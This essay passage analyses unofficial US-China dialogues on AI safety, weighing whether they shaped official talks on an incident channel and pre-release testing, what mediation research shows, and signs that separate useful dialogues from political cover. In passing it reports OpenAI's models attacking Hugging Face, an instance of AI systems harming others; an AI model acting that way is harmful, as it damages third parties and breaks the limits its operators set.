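The evidence that unofficial dialogues led to the official US-China talks on AI is weak. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did call for official talks at Davos in January 2026, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in Munich a month later. But Asia Society traces the dialogue to the trade negotiations. Trump had put Treasury Secretary Bessent in charge of these, which gave Bessent an opportunity to act on his long-standing interest in AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) likewise places September's exchange on AI within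 the economic and trade consultations. The American leaders of the Brookings dialogue had made their careers in defence, and their usual contacts were outside the Treasury.

Another explanation is Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had withheld from the public so that hackers couldn't exploit it, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* reported before the May summit. After the summit, Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, which sounds like a response to Mythos. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* also reported that some experts in China asked why a country without basic federal rules on AI should lead the conversation on safety.

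The case that Track II influenced the agenda is better. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security centre argued that a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrower steps, including technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The US and Chinese governments announced an incident channel in September. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

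Two of Xiao's proposals reached the official agenda within six months, and her centre has discussed such subjects with Americans since 2019. But governments have set up emergency hotlines since the Cuban missile crisis, and the Hugging Face attack in July gave them a new reason to want one. The United States proposed the notification system in September. American officials announced it before the leaders met, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

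The Chinese government could also have influenced Xiao, who may have known what it was considering and prepared readers for it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed incident reporting two days later, so the idea was already common among Chinese experts that week. Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which Beran was due to lead. That shows a close relationship between officials and a track two convener, but the speech came too late to show that the convener had influenced the dialogue.

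### Keeping evidence

Conveners could make claims of influence easier to test. A team could date its memos and briefing notes, record which office received each one, and agree to seal the file for ten or twenty years. Historians of Pugwash have had to work without such a file. The team could also ask officials who receive a briefing which of its ideas they already knew, since this is easy to ask at the time and hard to reconstruct later.

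Chinese participants may refuse to leave a written record of informal advice, since it could harm them if relations worsen. The two teams could still keep a dated list of topics and proposals without names. The list would show whether a proposal came before the government action it is said to have influenced, though not how the proposal reached the government. Claims of influence that fail this check need no further investigation.

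## Do dialogues reduce risk or provide cover?

Finding out whether dialogues usually help requires comparing many cases, including the failures, rather than tracing one idea from a meeting to a ministry. The AI dialogues are too few and too recent for this, but political scientists have compared mediation efforts and unofficial talks in violent conflicts.

### What researchers have measured

*The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) was the first statistical comparison of official and unofficial mediators across a large number of conflicts. Böhmelt argued that success depends on a mediator's resources and leverage, and his results supported this. Mediation by states and international organisations tended to work best, though official and unofficial mediators working together could do better than either alone.

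Raw success rates would have been misleading because mediators do not choose conflicts at random. If they mostly go where the fighting is worst, mediation will look less effective than it is. Böhmelt therefore used a selection model, which estimates both what makes mediation happen and what makes it succeed. Vance and Ritter (2014), in *Is peace a missing value or a zero?*, found that political scientists who use such models often misjudge the size and statistical significance of the effects they estimate. They cite Böhmelt's study as an example of the method's use but did not re-run it, so their finding adds some doubt about his ranking without overturning it.

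In *Dispute or Mediator?*, Pospieszna and Schneider (2014) studied mediation attempts in civil wars from 1945 to 2004 and reached a different result. They report that the mediator's identity did not systematically change the chance of an agreement. Mediators who pushed the parties towards a settlement did better, partly because they could build on earlier attempts.

Research on track two itself is closer to the AI dialogues but measures less. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, listed 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian projects from 1992 to 2004, interviewed 19 organisers and held two workshops with ten practitioners each. They asked organisers how they expected their work to reach decision-makers, and found that most had only vague ideas. One organiser wanted a dialogue to include only elites, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third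 wanted journalists. The study did not measure whether any project changed the conflict. Çuhadar and Dayton concluded that the field's beliefs about transfer to decision-makers had "yet to be validated".

Their count does show how much unofficial work depends on official talks. Between the Oslo agreement and the uprising of 2000, 28 projects aimed mainly at producing settlement proposals, compared with only nine after official negotiations collapsed. The later period was shorter, which explains part of the fall, but 14 projects in each period aimed mainly at improving relationships.

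Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) reviewed the evidence again a decade later in *Track 2 Dialogues*, and most of what they found on talks meant to influence policy still came from single case studies. Studies that compare cases can also mislead. *Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation* (2007), for example, compares five cases, all of them successes, so it can suggest how dialogues succeed but not how often they do.

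According to the review, most dialogues also seem to increase participants' understanding and empathy, but some of the gains disappear after people go home, especially if the conflict continues. Randomised experiments are rare. The United States Institute of Peace, which published the review, had funded more than 100 dialogue projects, and Fisher helped develop the method, so their caution about the evidence is more convincing.

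### How far the results apply to AI

The mediation studies are about third parties trying to end conflicts. No third party has comparable leverage over both Washington and Beijing, and most of the AI dialogues have no mediator. Böhmelt's finding that official mediators do best is therefore no reason to expect official AI talks to succeed. His finding on combined efforts is more relevant, because it suggests that unofficial talks are more useful when official ones are also under way.

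The outcomes differ too, because researchers can count peace agreements but not the AI accidents that a dialogue prevented. Fisher and colleagues also limited their review to violent conflicts between identity groups. In those conflicts, dialogue works partly by reducing prejudice, and prejudice is probably a small part of the disagreement over AI.

Some findings about transfer probably apply, since they concern how governments take advice. The review cites David Capie's research on Southeast Asia, which found that ideas move most easily when leaders are looking for new ones. It also cites Çuhadar's comparison of four Israeli–Palestinian dialogues, where ideas that reached only one side's leaders had little success. The AI dialogues could face the same problem. Several Chinese participants advise their government, while some participants find the Trump administration less interested than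 earlier ones, so ideas from the dialogues may have more trouble reaching leaders in Washington than in Beijing.

### Objections to the dialogues

Critics say the participants are too far from power. Nearly half of the practitioners Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed worried about inviting the "usual suspects", the same people each time, most of whom already favoured cooperation. An AI dialogue can easily have this problem, because people who think talking to China is foolish will rarely attend.

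Inviting more powerful people only partly solves the problem, because they tend to think less critically. Fisher and colleagues cite Herman Kraft, who called this the autonomy dilemma. Other researchers in the review recommend that a senior politician act as the dialogue's patron, so that independent participants still have someone to report to. The conveners could also invite a sceptic or two from each country. Agreement would be harder to reach, but a proposal accepted by a sceptic would be easier to defend in Congress or a Chinese ministry.

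Others object that Chinese participants speak for the state. Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that the Communist Party's aims for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists.

The Soviet record is the best evidence that dialogue can be useful even when one side's participants are under state control. Topchiev went to Pugwash with written orders and still carried Szilard's ideas to Khrushchev. Participants who repeat the official line also show foreigners what it is, and the foreigners can notice when it changes. But Chinese officials hear a range of American opinion, while Americans may hear only what Beijing permits. American participants should not report those views at home as independent support.

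Jeannette Chu, the former export control official, supports official talks partly because they reveal China's weaknesses, Chow reported. Critics who fear that talks leak useful knowledge can argue that Chinese officials could learn about American weaknesses in the same way. Unofficial meetings might reveal more to them because Americans speak more freely there.

The exchange probably favours the Americans, though, because American companies already publish more about their models' failures than Chinese companies do. Engineers could still leak their private judgements, such as which published safeguards they distrust. Suspicion of a leak can damage a dialogue even when nothing has leaked. Such suspicion helped to end the laboratory exchange with China after the Cox Report.

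Governments may also use talks to have something to announce at a summit, to look responsible, or to delay binding rules. Kimmel supports dialogue but acknowledges that drawn-out negotiations delay change, which he thinks is almost certainly what China wants in some areas.

Unofficial talks can delay a rule only if somebody was about to make it. No binding US–China agreement on AI was close to completion in 2026, and Trump rejected calls to slow development for reasons unrelated to track two. The risk of delay is greater in domestic politics, where a company could tell legislators that new testing rules should wait until the experts agree with the Chinese. Kimmel's remedy for official talks is to start with easy exchanges of information on one or two subjects, then move to real technical cooperation. If talks still involved only exchanges of information after two years, they would look much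 more like stalling.

People can use the same words while having different aims. Colville tested this by asking three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Each model's maker had signed the 2024 safety pledge or helped draft the related standard. The answers from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models included no programmes and contained praise for the government's cultural policy. The answer from Alibaba's model included some programmes but added official language about national unity. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, yet when Colville asked its model about Taiwan's democratisation, the answer was that none had occurred.

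Colville's test doesn't show that these companies ignore biological weapons or loss of control, and he agrees that scientists are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. Dialogue is one of the easier ways to find such differences. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, for example, identified differences over autonomous weapons. The objection is strongest against short joint statements, which readers may mistake for agreement on everything that "safety" covers.

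Finally, states and companies can point to dialogue while they race. Days before Xi's state visit, Trump wrote on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Dylan Welch, who quotes the post in an article for the German Marshall Fund, notes that the same administration has set up a review of models before release that is voluntary in name but forceful in practice. A government's racing language is therefore a poor guide to what it will do.

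The Cold War offers some support to both sides of this argument. The Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, nearly three decades after the first Pugwash conference, so dialogue did not stop the arms race. But there is little reason to think the race would have been slower without it. The AI developers who met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023 kept the meetings secret, whereas companies looking for cover would have advertised them.

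### China as the risk

Some American policymakers think the main AI danger is China itself. According to Kimmel, they cite China's poor record on cyber and trade commitments, the copying of American models, the spread of Chinese open models, and models that reflect authoritarian values. On this view, a safety dialogue treats the main source of danger as a partner, and any restraint it produces would bind the United States more than China.

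The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking showed that this is a strong argument against agreements nobody can verify, but it is a weaker argument against talking. An American lead would not have stopped OpenAI's own models from attacking Hugging Face, and a terrorist could misuse an American model too. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks and accept that the two countries will never agree on censorship, but they could still discuss the risks that threaten both. Someone who shares Chu's reasoning could also regard China as the main danger and want more meetings to learn about it.

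China has its own hawks. Kimmel cites a recent article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. He also describes Plan A, a Western scenario in which a deal with China leads to declarations of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029. Beijing may see such proposals as a disguised attempt to contain it. China is building up its nuclear forces instead of negotiating limits from a weaker position, and Kimmel expects it to treat AI the same way.

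Unofficial talks are unlikely to persuade hawks in either country, but they can show those hawks which proposals the other side's experts reject and why. One example is a pause that would preserve an American lead.

### Arguments for the dialogues

Dialogues take some travel and staff time and give each side information about the other, which is useful even when it is bad news. When American AI companies called for a global slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese response was cool. People who had spent years in these meetings could have predicted that, and might have suggested a different proposal.

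Sceptics can reply that participants hear only what the other side wants them to hear, and that the information is of limited use if nobody in government asks for it.

Dialogues should also give each side people to call in a crisis. Governments tend to close official channels when they most need them, as China did after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Kimmel also mentions a major break after the 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter. Unofficial channels sometimes reopen sooner, as the CSIS–CICIR talks on hacking did.

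However, a professor cannot order anyone to shut down a model, and a Chinese scholar may need permission to take a call from abroad during a crisis. No publicly known crisis has tested the contacts made in the AI dialogues. Their most likely use is that someone the other side already knows could say that an incident was an accident, and might be believed a little sooner than a spokesman.

The third benefit is having proposals ready when leaders want them. This fits Capie's finding, and the best AI example is Xiao Qian's call for an incident channel four months before the governments announced one, although it is only plausible that she influenced them. Dialogues can also follow up on what leaders say. Sarah Beran said that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations would build its next meeting around whatever Trump and Xi said together. Fisher and colleagues note that dialogues often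 help to solve problems in carrying out agreements. They could help with the incident channel, which lacks a definition of an incident.

All three benefits depend on governments. Scott Kennedy made this point in an interview that KPBS carried, saying that track two can "buy time" but cannot fill a vacuum of leadership. The drop in Israeli–Palestinian proposals after 2000 is consistent with his view, since there was less reason to draft terms when nobody was negotiating.

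Buying time is also less useful in AI than in some other disputes. If a dialogue keeps relations from getting worse for a year, models will still be more capable at the end of it. The time is valuable only if somebody uses it, for example to agree on a test or build the incident channel. The two governments have since announced a regular dialogue, so unofficial work now has an official process to support.

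### Signs of a useful dialogue and of cover

Observers can't see inside a private meeting, but they can look for outside signs that it is useful. A sign helps only if useful dialogues show it much more often than dialogues that provide cover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks the two kinds are equally likely. If 90 per cent of useful dialogues and 80 per cent of covering ones publish a friendly joint statement, such a statement raises the chance that the dialogue is useful only from 50 to 53 per cent. If 40 per cent of useful dialogues but only 5 per cent of covering ones lead a participant's company to disclose a failed safety test, a disclosure raises the chance to 89 per cent. Actions that could hurt a participant are therefore better evidence than friendly statements.

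| What to look at | Sign of use | Sign of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Positions over time | Written positions change, or disagreements become more precise | The same points return at every round |
| Participants | Newcomers, engineers and some sceptics attend | The same supporters attend each time |
| Officials | Both governments ask for briefings and send back questions | Officials mention the talks only at summits |
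| Results | Tests, definitions or procedures that others can try | General principles with no next step |
| Costs | A company or government discloses, delays or limits something | Companies cite the talks as a reason to postpone rules |
| Crises | Meetings continue and people answer calls | Meetings stop at the first political dispute |

No single row is enough to tell whether a dialogue reduces risk or provides cover. A dialogue can stop in a crisis because one government forbade it to meet, and useful talks may have to keep their best results private. Some dialogues will show signs of both, since a scientist can learn something useful at a meeting that her government regards as good publicity.

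These signs distinguish some of the dialogues from others. The CSIS–CICIR talks did badly on positions but well on crises. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have published definitions that others can use and have shifted their focus from weapons towards loss of control. The International Dialogues' demands have become more specific over time, though many of the same people sign each text. There is little evidence so far that the dialogues have led participants to give anything up. No company or government has publicly said that it delayed a model or disclosed a failure because of an unofficial dialogue.
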